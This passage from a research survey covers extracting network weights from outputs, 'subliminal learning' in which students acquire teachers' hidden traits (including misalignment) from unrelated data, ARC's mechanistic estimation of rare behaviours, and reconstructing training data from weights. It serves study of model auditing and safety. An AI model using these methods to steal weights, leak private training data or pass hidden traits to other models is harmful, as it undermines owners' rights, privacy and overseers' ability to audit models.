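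High-precision outputs are just as important, because a bend is a small difference between slopes. If an interface rounds its outputs to four decimal places, a slope measured between two inputs 0.01 apart can be wrong by 0.01, enough to hide many bends. Even with 64-bit outputs, errors build up from layer to layer. Foerster and colleagues typically recovered weights with errors between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸. When they used weights of this precision for the earlier layers of an MNIST network, the next layer's errors grew to between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. A refinement step can reduce the errors, but in a small test it took 33 times as long as the recovery.

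The boundary methods don't assume anything about which weights training tends to produce. Carlini and colleagues state that their results don't depend on how the weights were chosen, and Liu and colleagues say the same of theirs. So these successes aren't evidence that gradient descent confines networks to a small set.

They also use far more answers than the number of bits in the weights would require. The three million answers used in 2020 could carry up to 190 million bits, about 60 times as many as it takes to write down the network's weights at 32 bits each. The eight-layer digit network took about 44,000 queries per weight. A training prior might reduce the number of queries by indicating where rarely active neurons are likely to switch, or by supplying good initial guesses for a network fine-tuned from a public model.

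## Does a shared starting point help a copy recover its teacher?

Someone copying a model that was fine-tuned from a public one already has the weights from which its training started. Distillation experiments, in which a student network trains on a teacher network's outputs, give an idea of how much those weights help. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student with the same starting point as its teacher can acquire a trait from outputs that seem unrelated to that trait. For example, if a language model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and another copy of the original model is fine-tuned on those lists, that copy starts to prefer owls too. They call this subliminal learning. Researchers can isolate the effect of the starting point by keeping the teacher's outputs fixed and changing only where the student starts.

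### One step towards the teacher

Suppose teacher and student both start at the weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher by a small displacement d. The student then sees the teacher's outputs on some inputs. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀, with one row per output. The teacher's outputs have changed by about Jd, so the student's squared error is ½‖Jd‖² and its gradient is −JᵀJd. A gradient step of size η moves the student by

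$$\Delta = \eta\,J^\top J d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore has a component in the teacher's direction unless Jd = 0, which means that the teacher's training left these outputs unchanged. This holds for any inputs and outputs. If d was a gradient step on some task, it points in a direction that lowers that task's loss, so the student's step also lowers that loss, to first order, without using the task's data. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for a single, sufficiently small step.

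In a linear model with three weights, the teacher and student both start at (0, 0, 0), and the teacher moves by d = (1, 2, 0). The student sees only the teacher's output on the input (1, 1, 1), which is 3. One gradient step with a step size of 0.1 moves the student to (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). The inner product of this movement with d is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, which equals 0.1 × 3², and the student's distance to the teacher falls from 2.24 to 1.86. On the input (1, 0, 0), which the student wasn't trained on, its output rises from 0 to 0.3, closer to the teacher's 1. But its output on (0, 0, 1) also rises to 0.3, while the teacher's is still 0, so moving towards the teacher in weight space doesn't improve the copy on every input.

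With more steps, the student reaches (1, 1, 1), the point nearest its start that fits the answer, and stops there. It is still 1.41 away from the teacher. More training on the same query can't reduce that distance, but training on two more independent queries would reduce it to zero.

If the student starts at (5, 0, 0) instead, its output on the query is 5, which is too high, so it moves by (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2). The inner product of this step with d is −0.6. The difference between the two starting points outweighs the change that training made to the teacher. In a nonlinear network, the derivatives at the two starting points also differ, so the same output error would produce different weight changes.

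The result covers one small step from a shared start. If the teacher has moved far, Jd no longer approximates the change in its outputs, and the student's derivatives change once it moves. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, measured the first effect in small digit classifiers. As the teachers' displacements grew, the cosine between the student's actual first step and JᵀJd fell from 0.98 to 0.87.

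### Digits learned from noise

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a handwritten-digit classifier with ten digit logits and three auxiliary logits. The teacher learns to classify digits using a loss that includes only the digit logits. Training still changes the auxiliary logits because they depend on the same hidden layers. A student with the same starting weights then learns to reproduce the teacher's auxiliary logits on images of random noise. The student's training includes no digit images and none of the teacher's digit logits, but it still classifies digits far better than chance.

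Kitkana and Arora repeated this with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). The students averaged 55% accuracy, with individual runs between 26% and 76%, compared with about 10% for chance. Li, Ying and colleagues tested a network with one hidden layer in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). Accuracy was 75% with a shared start and 9.5% when the student started from different random weights. Freezing the hidden layer during distillation reduced accuracy to 8%, while freezing the output layers left it at 73%, so the student acquires its ability in the hidden layer.

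The number of auxiliary outputs limits how much of the teacher's change the student picks up. In a forum post, zroe1 reported that the student's last hidden layer changes noticeably in about as many directions as there are auxiliary outputs, so the student learns a low-rank approximation of what the teacher learned. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply with the number of auxiliary outputs, then levelled off somewhere between five and ten, at no more than about 83%.

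The inputs also matter. Li and colleagues got better results from random noise than from real pictures of digits, which they attribute to noise exciting a wider range of directions in the hidden layer. Before training any students, Madl computed the cosine between the student's first step and d for each of 54 kinds of noise. This cosine predicted the ranking of the students' final accuracies with a rank correlation of 0.95. However, an outsider couldn't use it to choose queries, because computing d requires the teacher's weights. An outsider could observe how much the student's error on the auxiliary outputs fell during training, but this didn't predict accuracy at all.

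A later experiment shows that most of the starting weights don't have to match. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) re-randomized the student's weights one part at a time. Re-randomizing both hidden layers made learning less efficient, but with enough auxiliary outputs the student still learned to classify digits. It could also have a different number of layers or be a convolutional network. Accuracy fell to chance when they re-randomized the digit output layer, and nearly to chance when they re-randomized the auxiliary output layer. Controls that re-randomize every weight also change these two layers, which would explain why those controls fail.

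The auxiliary outputs are weighted sums of the activity in the last hidden layer. If the student uses the same weighted sums and matches enough of them on enough inputs, its last hidden layer has to behave like the teacher's, even if the weights in earlier layers differ. Its digit layer can then classify digits from that activity, as long as the teacher's digit layer hasn't moved far from its starting weights. With 50 auxiliary outputs, the two output layers hold about 15,000 of the network's 282,000 weights. So in this setting, sharing about 5% of the starting weights can be enough, if they are the output layers' weights. Sharing all of the starting weights isn't always enough. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, the output layers drifted during training and the student's accuracy collapsed.

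### Owls in lists of numbers

In the main language-model experiments, Cloud and colleagues prompted a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal or tree and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that broke a strict number format and fine-tuned the same original model, the student, on the rest. In the version of the study published in *Nature* in April 2026, a GPT-4.1 student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite (Nature Asia, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data*, 2026). Code and written-out reasoning also transmitted traits, and students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned.

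Cloud and colleagues then gave the same data to students based on other models. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of GPT-4.1 nano but not those of Qwen2.5, a model from another company. Most pairs of different GPT models also had no effect on each other. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably share an earlier checkpoint.

The shared starting point here is a fully pretrained model, which is much more than a shared random initialisation. Switching to another company's model changes the architecture and training data along with the weights, so these controls can't show which of the three matters. The one-step result doesn't directly cover the prompted teachers, because a prompted teacher has the same weights as the student, which makes d zero. The derivation applies to them only if some small change of weights would imitate the prompt.

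### Initialisation, data order and corpus

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated these factors using two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, whose training runs are public. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, collected number sequences from them and fine-tuned each student on 10,000 of these. They then measured how likely the student was to complete phrases such as "My favorite animal is the" with the teacher's animal. Control students trained on numbers from models without the added preference. A run counted as a success if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control did. If the teachers' preferences made no difference, the success rate would rarely exceed 6%.

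| Models | Shared by teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia | initialisation, not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia | data order, not initialisation | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia | neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo | everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo | initialisation, not corpus | 37% | 2.1 points |
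| OLMo | corpus, not initialisation | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo | neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

The gains are in percentage points of probability, compared with a matched control. The medians leave out unsuccessful runs, so they overstate the typical effect, especially in rows with low success rates.

In Pythia, knowing the initialisation clearly helps recover the teacher even without the data order, but knowing only the data order helps little. Knowing both helps far more than knowing either one. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that tiny differences early in training can send two networks to different basins. Two Pythia models with the same initialisation but differently shuffled data have a whole pretraining run in which to diverge.

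The OLMo results show less benefit from a shared initialisation than the Pythia results. Sharing only the initialisation did no better than sharing neither the initialisation nor the corpus, while sharing only the corpus did slightly better. The two families aren't directly comparable, because all the Pythia models trained on the same corpus, even those in the "neither" row. The row for a shared data order also depends on very few models. The published Pythia variants were supposed to have different starting weights but had the same ones, so Tang and colleagues retrained two models themselves.

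Transfer also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes, in 18% of runs, and between Pythia and OLMo, in 14%. So a shared start isn't strictly necessary, although Cloud and colleagues' first experiments had suggested that it was. The gains were usually a few points, but a few runs had much larger ones. The largest gain between Pythia models that shared neither initialisation nor data order was 61 points.

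The starting point matters less when students are trained on more of the teacher's output. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities, for text that the students generated. The preference then transferred in all four kinds of pair, with no consistent advantage for students based on the teacher's own model. But these probabilities include those of the animal words, so they show the teacher's preference fairly directly. When Tang and colleagues restricted training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, some transfer remained between copies of the same model, but almost none from the 160-million-weight Pythia to the 410-million-weight one.

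Transfer can also fail when the student and teacher share the complete starting point. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment with models saved partway through pretraining. At early checkpoints, the teachers learned their preferences almost perfectly, but students starting from the same checkpoint barely acquired them from the numbers. Transfer rose sharply at later checkpoints. Some checkpoints made good teachers but poor students, and others the reverse. Across pairs of Pythia checkpoints, scoring each checkpoint separately as a teacher and as a student, and correcting for how close the two checkpoints were, explained 90–97% of the variation in transfer in held-out pairs.

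### What the student learns, and from what

Researchers proposed several explanations in 2026. Some concern why training on unrelated outputs improves the trait, while others concern what changes inside the student or which features of the data carry the signal. Many could therefore be true at once.

Li and colleagues extend the one-step calculation with a kernel, a matrix that relates a change in one output to the resulting change in another. Over many steps, the kernel splits into three parts. One pushes the student towards the teacher's task. The other two come from changing derivatives and from the teacher's other training examples, and Li and colleagues argue that these behave like noise and average out. They support this with experiments but don't prove it.

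Kitkana and Arora tested the same idea by intervening in training. At each step in the digit experiment, they compared the gradient for matching the auxiliary logits with the gradient for classifying digits. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but the gradients were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075. Removing the small shared component whenever it was positive reduced accuracy from 55% to 10%, though the students still matched the auxiliary logits just as well.

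This is strong evidence that weak but persistent alignment causes the effect in digit classifiers. It also means that the teacher's answers don't determine whether the student can classify digits, since two students can fit those answers equally well when only one of them has that ability. Ordinary gradient descent from the shared start leads to the student that can classify digits.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a student language model learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. They calculated the average shift that a prompt such as "You love cats" causes in the teacher's activity. Removing this shift while the teacher generated numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. Fine-tuning gave the students a similar shift, and removing that shift eliminated more than half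 of the acquired preference. Across 16 animals, preferences did not transfer for those whose vectors failed to change the original model's preferences.

If this is right, the student has very little to recover. A steering vector in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, while the full model has about seven billion weights. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that even fewer numbers may be enough. They trained students to match the internal activity of a teacher that favored cats in two to five of the 3,584 coordinates, chosen at random. The students still named cats in 50–63% of their answers, compared with about 3% for the original model.

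Tang and colleagues tested whether number frequencies alone could transmit a teacher's preference. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's sequences, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's sequences with an independent draw from those frequencies. Although the order of the numbers no longer carried any information, the sequences still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments on larger chat models had shuffled a teacher's numbers across its responses and lost most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) interprets that loss as a sign that the teacher acts almost like a random network when it generates data, so that only a student with similar internal structure can recover the trait from the patterns. The Pythia results don't fit this account well, since number frequencies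 alone transmit much of the preference there.

Madl found a way for a teacher's preferences to pass to a student that doesn't depend on the initialisation. Because a language model's width is much smaller than its vocabulary, related words share directions in the output layer. Madl trained teachers to favour a word such as "seven" and excluded that word from the student's loss. The student's probability for it still rose from less than 0.0001 to about 0.5, because learning the teacher's probabilities for "eight" and "nine" raised "seven" as well. Making the output weights for "seven" perpendicular to those of its neighbours stopped this. Different pretrained models develop similar relations between words, which could explain some of the transfer between unrelated models. The effect was much weaker in number sequences like those Cloud and colleagues used, where the probability was about 0.02.

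### Does it take Adam?

Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning in language models requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. In their experiments with low-rank adapters (LoRA), a small fraction of the adapter weights had very large gradients. Under plain SGD, these large gradients dominated each step and masked the weak signal along the steering vector, whereas Adam scaled them down. Subliminal learning also failed in all three models they tried when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

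Tang and colleagues got the opposite result in Pythia-160M. Plain SGD transferred the preference once they used a much higher learning rate than for Adam, and it worked with full fine-tuning too. They report that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) also found that SGD works at a suitable learning rate, although their own success without LoRA contradicts that paper's title. Blank and colleagues, however, couldn't reproduce an earlier success with SGD. One clear success is enough to show that Adam isn't necessary in every language model, but it may still be necessary in practice for some models at ordinary learning rates.

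The one-step guarantee applies to plain gradient descent but not to Adam. Suppose the teacher's weights move by (2, 1, 0) and the student is trained on the teacher's output for the input (−1, 3, 0), which has risen by 1. A gradient step moves the student's weights along (−1, 3, 0), whose inner product with the teacher's displacement is −2 + 3 = 1. Sign descent, which Adam often resembles, moves them along (−1, 1, 0), and the inner product is −2 + 1 = −1. The student's output on this input improves, but its weights move against the teacher's displacement. Adam's success in language models therefore needs an explanation beyond the theorem, such as the one Blank and colleagues propose.

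### How much of the teacher comes across

A preference for owls is a small part of a model's behaviour, and a short prompt can also produce it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by teaching a language model an arbitrary function, a randomly initialised network with 420 weights that turns four integers into four others. After 50,000 examples, the predictions of this model, the teacher, explained 92% of the variance in the correct outputs. The teacher then wrote 250,000 word lists and 10,000 answers to general instructions. Dubiński and colleagues removed everything containing words from the task's prompt or any digits, and trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's probabilities for the remaining text.

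The student explained 38% of the variance, compared with 27% for the best linear formula, so it had learned some of the network's nonlinear behaviour. The effect was weaker for two other random networks. A student trained only on the teacher's words, without the probabilities, explained none of the variance, though it learned to answer with four integers.

The experiment also shows that a steering vector can't account for everything students learn. Dubiński and colleagues optimised one directly for the task. It and the student each explained 39% on ordinary test inputs, but on inputs outside the range used to train the teacher, the vector explained 11% and the student 29%.

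Conditional behaviour also transferred in part. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on number sequences from this teacher answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. In all these cases the student recovered a trait or some accuracy on a task, which is well short of the teacher's whole function. Brockers and colleagues brought digit classifiers close to their teachers' accuracy, but even those students could still make different mistakes from their teachers or disagree with them on unusual inputs.

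Unrelated outputs are also an inefficient source of evidence for an outsider who can choose the queries. Anyone who wanted to copy the 420-weight network could have queried the teacher on chosen integers, and each answer would have been a nearly correct example of the function. A shared starting point matters most when the outsider can't make such direct queries or doesn't know which ones to make.

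## What can be computed from a network's weights?

Anyone with a network's weights can compute its output on any input, but there are usually far too many inputs to try them all. People therefore tend to sample, running the network on some random inputs and averaging the results. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. An event that happens on one input in a billion will probably not appear in a million samples.

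A mechanistic estimate predicts a network's behaviour from its weights instead of by running it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, wants such estimates for powerful AI systems because these might do serious harm only in situations that no test included. Its main result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output, over Gaussian inputs, of a given multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary fully connected network, with random weights. Here the network is fixed and the inputs vary, whereas the Gaussian processes in Mingard and colleagues' experiments described many random networks on fixed inputs.

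### From one neuron to many layers

Suppose the sum Z entering a ReLU neuron follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The neuron outputs zero on the negative half, so its mean output is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,Z)] = \int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

The mean of the squared output is exactly 1/2, half of what it would be without the ReLU, so the variance is exactly 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341.

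Mean outputs are harder to compute in the next layer. Suppose a second-layer neuron receives the difference between two first-layer outputs computed from independent inputs. This difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If it were Gaussian, the second neuron's mean output would be 0.399 × √0.682, or about 0.329, but the true value is 0.282. The Gaussian assumption fails because the difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both first-layer neurons are off. The approximation improves with width. If the second-layer neuron instead adds up fifty independent differences of this kind, their sum is nearly Gaussian and the same calculation is only about 0.1% too high.

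Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, also tracks how far the distribution is from a Gaussian. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure departures from it. In the two-neuron example, the third cumulant is zero by symmetry, and correcting for the fourth lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313, which removes about a third of the error.

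The algorithm starts with the Gaussian input distribution and updates the cumulants up to some order K at every layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix W is easy, because it turns the means μ into Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ, and higher cumulants follow a similar exact rule. The activation function requires an approximation. If the sums entering two ReLU neurons are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, the covariance of their outputs is

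$$\frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} + \dots$$

Different neurons in a wide random network have correlations of around 1/√n, where n is the width, so the first term gives nearly the whole answer. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, and in that case the first term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances and their higher-order counterparts separately. For odd K, they also keep one summary number from the next order up. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

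### The cost compared with sampling

Running a network of width n takes about n² operations per layer, and reaching an error of ε by sampling takes about 1/ε² runs, for a total of about n²/ε² operations. The best version of cumulant propagation needs about n/ε², a factor of n fewer. For an error of 1/n, for example, the number of operations grows like n⁴ with sampling and n³ with cumulant propagation.

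The theorem describes the average over random Gaussian weights as the width grows and the depth stays fixed. It assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a target error no larger than about 1/n. For larger errors, the proof shows only that the method matches sampling, up to a constant factor.

In experiments on ReLU networks, Wu and colleagues used about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, their best algorithms beat sampling over a range of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But they often took longer to run, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to code that nobody had seriously optimised for the hardware.

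The advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. At the same width, it was a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows at most like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, so doubling the depth could multiply it by eight when K = 3. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to find better algorithms, including black-box ones. Its second phase, described in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep and has a deadline of 17 October 2026.

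Wu and colleagues also estimated the probabilities of rare events. They replaced the last ReLU with a rule that outputs 1 if the incoming sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of an event. Their third-order estimate took about as much compute as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, a hundred times too rare to expect one in that many samples, its relative error was under 30%. Sampling would usually find none, and a single occurrence would make the estimate a hundred times too high. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times too rare to sample. It works because the sum entering a neuron in a wide random network is almost Gaussian, so the sum's low-order cumulants determine fairly well how much of its distribution lies above 3, even if no sample has landed there.

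### Why training breaks the method

In a random network, deviations from a Gaussian shrink predictably as their order rises. Training can make a particular high-order deviation important, and an algorithm that tracks only the lowest orders will miss it.

Suppose three neurons a, b and c each output +1 or −1 with equal probability. Any two are independent, but training has made the product of all three always equal 1. Their means and covariances are the same as for three independent coin flips. A neuron in the next layer that computes max(0, a + b + c − 2) outputs 1 when all three are +1 and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1/4, but it would be 1/8 for coin flips, so an estimate based on means and covariances would be half the true value.

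The third cumulant would correct the error here. But ten neurons can have the same kind of relationship, with any nine of them independent, and then only a tenth-order cumulant shows it. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 3 × 10^17 groups of ten, too many to track, so the estimator needs a way to identify the group that matters.

One experiment suggests that even a little training makes cumulant propagation less effective. The method's estimates are differentiable, so Wu and colleagues could use it to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with SGD using similar compute per step. They suggest that this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and a partly trained student is no longer random.

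An earlier attempt on small language models also fell short of black-box methods. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on models of one to four layers, where the rare event was that a chosen word was the model's most likely next token. These events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could run the model about 100,000 times. The best white-box method split the model's final internal activity into two parts and recombined parts from different samples as if they were independent. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects the estimate for this.

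### An explanation built during training

ARC hopes to handle trained networks by giving the estimator an explanation, which it also calls advice, that identifies the deviations to track. The explanation would start empty for the random network and change a little with each gradient step. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the rule for updating the explanation as the inductive step. That rule doesn't exist yet. One proposal is for the explanation to describe a more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained weights look like a random draw, though ARC doubts this would work exactly as stated.

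ARC believes that good explanations exist because of a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle, set out in ARC's *Competing with sampling*. Let M_θ be a network with weights θ that takes a context c and a further input x. The principle holds that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π not much longer than the weights themselves, such that

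$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs, and G may take about as long as those runs would. The context is random because, if there were only one average to estimate, π could contain the answer.

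G must also be mechanistic, a property ARC hasn't managed to define formally. Informally, it means that G may never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network with n-bit inputs outputs 0 on average, but a hundred tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n until it had an explanation of why the other inputs should also give 1.

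This restriction makes estimation harder when a network has no structure to exploit, but ARC expects it to help when there is some. If an event requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, about three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and their product is the probability of the event. Observing the event directly would take around 10^18 samples.

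An explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it, as with the keyed family of functions. An ARC researcher points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be rewritten so that its code hides how the original worked. If a network's weights were obfuscated like this, studying them after training would be hopeless. ARC therefore also states a version of the principle in which a second algorithm builds the explanation alongside training, using the same random seed and at most a fixed multiple of the training time. A developer could run this algorithm, but not an outsider who had only the finished weights.

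### Networks with a few hundred weights

The trained networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* show how far off this is. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has most closely studied a family of recurrent networks trained to report the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read the sequence one number at a time and update a small internal state.

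| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Best estimate of accuracy from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

The smallest network divides the plane of possible inputs into six regions. In each region, it compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁ for some positive coefficients a₀ and a₁. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. In these two regions, the coefficients agree to about one part in 2^11, so the network is wrong only in a sliver beside the line. The sliver contains about one in 2π × 2^11 inputs, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

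ARC also counts the bits of coincidence that an explanation leaves unexplained or requires checking. For this network, ARC checked the signs and sizes of weights (14 bits), which coefficient was larger in four regions (4 bits), and the near-equality in the other two (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, which is plausibly true here. Checking every region doesn't work for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-weight network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries, and it considers that network more or less understood.

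In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do. One stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others help compute the maximum of the sequence with one number left out. This helps with the task because the maximum drops to the second-largest number only when the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But ARC couldn't interpret the dense connections of most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network, or match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones. The approximations also get worse for more complicated neurons.

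Running this network on ten thousand random sequences measures its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has no equally accurate way to deduce it from the weights with the same amount of computation, and has posed finding one as an open challenge. A commenter on a later ARC post claimed to have solved it with a method whose code is in a private repository. According to the commenter's summary, the network errs only when two numbers next to each other in rank are too close together, and the calculated accuracy exactly equals the sampled accuracy of 0.953019. Sampling noise would normally make the sampled accuracy differ slightly from a calculation that didn't depend on the samples, so the exact match may mean that the method classified the errors in those same samples.

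### Christiano's odds

In August 2026 Paul Christiano, who had just returned to lead ARC, put the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. These goals include explaining trained models automatically and efficiently, on real-world data as well as formally defined inputs, before AI makes ARC's work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. The plan assumes both, and ARC needs the second assumption to hold if gradient descent is to produce the explanation along with the phenomenon. If the plan fails, Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

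One reader called ARC's plan a bet on P = NP. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but is unrelated to P = NP. The comparison would be stronger if ARC meant to explain arbitrary weights without following how they were trained, since some weights could hide a cipher. An algorithm that follows training has access to information that would make searching for such hidden structure unnecessary, but nobody has shown that it can use this information in a network with interesting structure. The ARC researcher who raised the problem of obfuscation also wrote that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure on toy examples would be a bad sign.

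Another reader objected that even a complete account of a network's computation would not show whether its behaviour was what people wanted, since that depends on their intentions and circumstances. This limits what ARC could do with an explanation but doesn't affect whether ARC can find one. Christiano told a different commenter that ARC is starting with precisely defined quantities and has only partial ideas about the rest. Others asked whether the approach would work for systems that keep learning after release, or for many agents that interact over long periods.

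### Recovering the training data

ARC's method works best before training has done anything. Other methods work only because of what training does to the weights. The KKT conditions that gradient descent approaches in a homogeneous classifier make the weights, up to scale, a sum of gradients, one for each training example xᵢ, multiplied by its label yᵢ and a coefficient λᵢ. Someone who has the weights can treat the examples and coefficients as the unknowns and try to solve for them. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the incoming weights of neuron j satisfy

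$$w_j \approx a_j \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i$$

where a_j is its outgoing weight. Every neuron's incoming weights are therefore a mixture of the training images that activate it. If only one image at the margin activates a neuron, the weights are a scaled copy of that image. If a second neuron responds to this image and one other, subtracting the right multiple of the first image leaves the other.

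Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022) reconstructed training images from network weights in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 500 images, to separate odd digits from even ones or vehicles from animals. Starting from random candidate images, they used gradient descent to adjust the images and their coefficients until the resulting sum nearly matched the network's weights. Dozens of the results were recognisable copies of training images. For colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the 500 images and their coefficients contain about 1.5 million unknowns, and the network's roughly four million weights provide more than enough equations. The method can't recover images away from the margin, because their coefficients are zero and they drop out of the equation.

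Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues extended the method in 2023 to networks with several classes, to convolutional networks and to other losses, including those used for regression. They found that weight decay made more images recoverable and improved the quality of the reconstructions. In 2024, Oz and colleagues applied the method to classifiers trained on top of large pretrained image models. They reconstructed the pretrained model's internal description of each picture and used it to produce a high-resolution image. They identified good reconstructions by looking for candidates that clustered together, whereas the earlier work had compared candidates with the real training set.

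A training set that solves the equation may not be the real one. In *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), Refael and colleagues proved that without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many training sets can satisfy the KKT conditions, some of them arbitrarily far from the real one. Knowing that pixels lie in a fixed range, or that the data are natural images, rules out many of the false solutions. The paper also reports that longer training, which brings a network closer to satisfying the KKT conditions, can make reconstruction harder.

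### Learning from other networks' weights

Researchers can also predict a network's properties from its weights without working out how the weights produce them. They train many networks, record a property of each, and train another network to predict that property from the weights. Unterthiner and colleagues did this in 2020 with 120,000 small convolutional networks. Simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean and variance, explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy among networks the predictor hadn't seen. The predictors could also rank networks trained on other datasets by accuracy.

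Statistics like these don't depend on the order of the neurons. A predictor that reads the raw weights has to learn that reordering the neurons doesn't change what the network computes, or its designers have to build this into its architecture, as Navon and colleagues did in 2023. This is mostly not a problem for networks fine-tuned from the same original. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2025) found that a linear classifier that reads a single layer often works for such networks, while learning across networks with different originals requires more complex methods. The paper's own method predicted which categories of images a model had been trained on and matched fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion to text descriptions.

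In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a language model in many known ways and used the results to train an adapter. When they added this adapter to a newly fine-tuned version of the same model, the model could describe in words how its fine-tuning had changed it, including hidden behaviours of the kinds they tested.

These predictors generalise from networks with known properties, so they are reliable only for similar networks. ARC's rule against assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones would exclude them. They also recover much less than the function a network computes. Someone who knows that a classifier is 90% accurate and was trained on pictures of dogs still doesn't know which pictures it gets wrong.

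## Can ordinary training produce a network that resists recovery?

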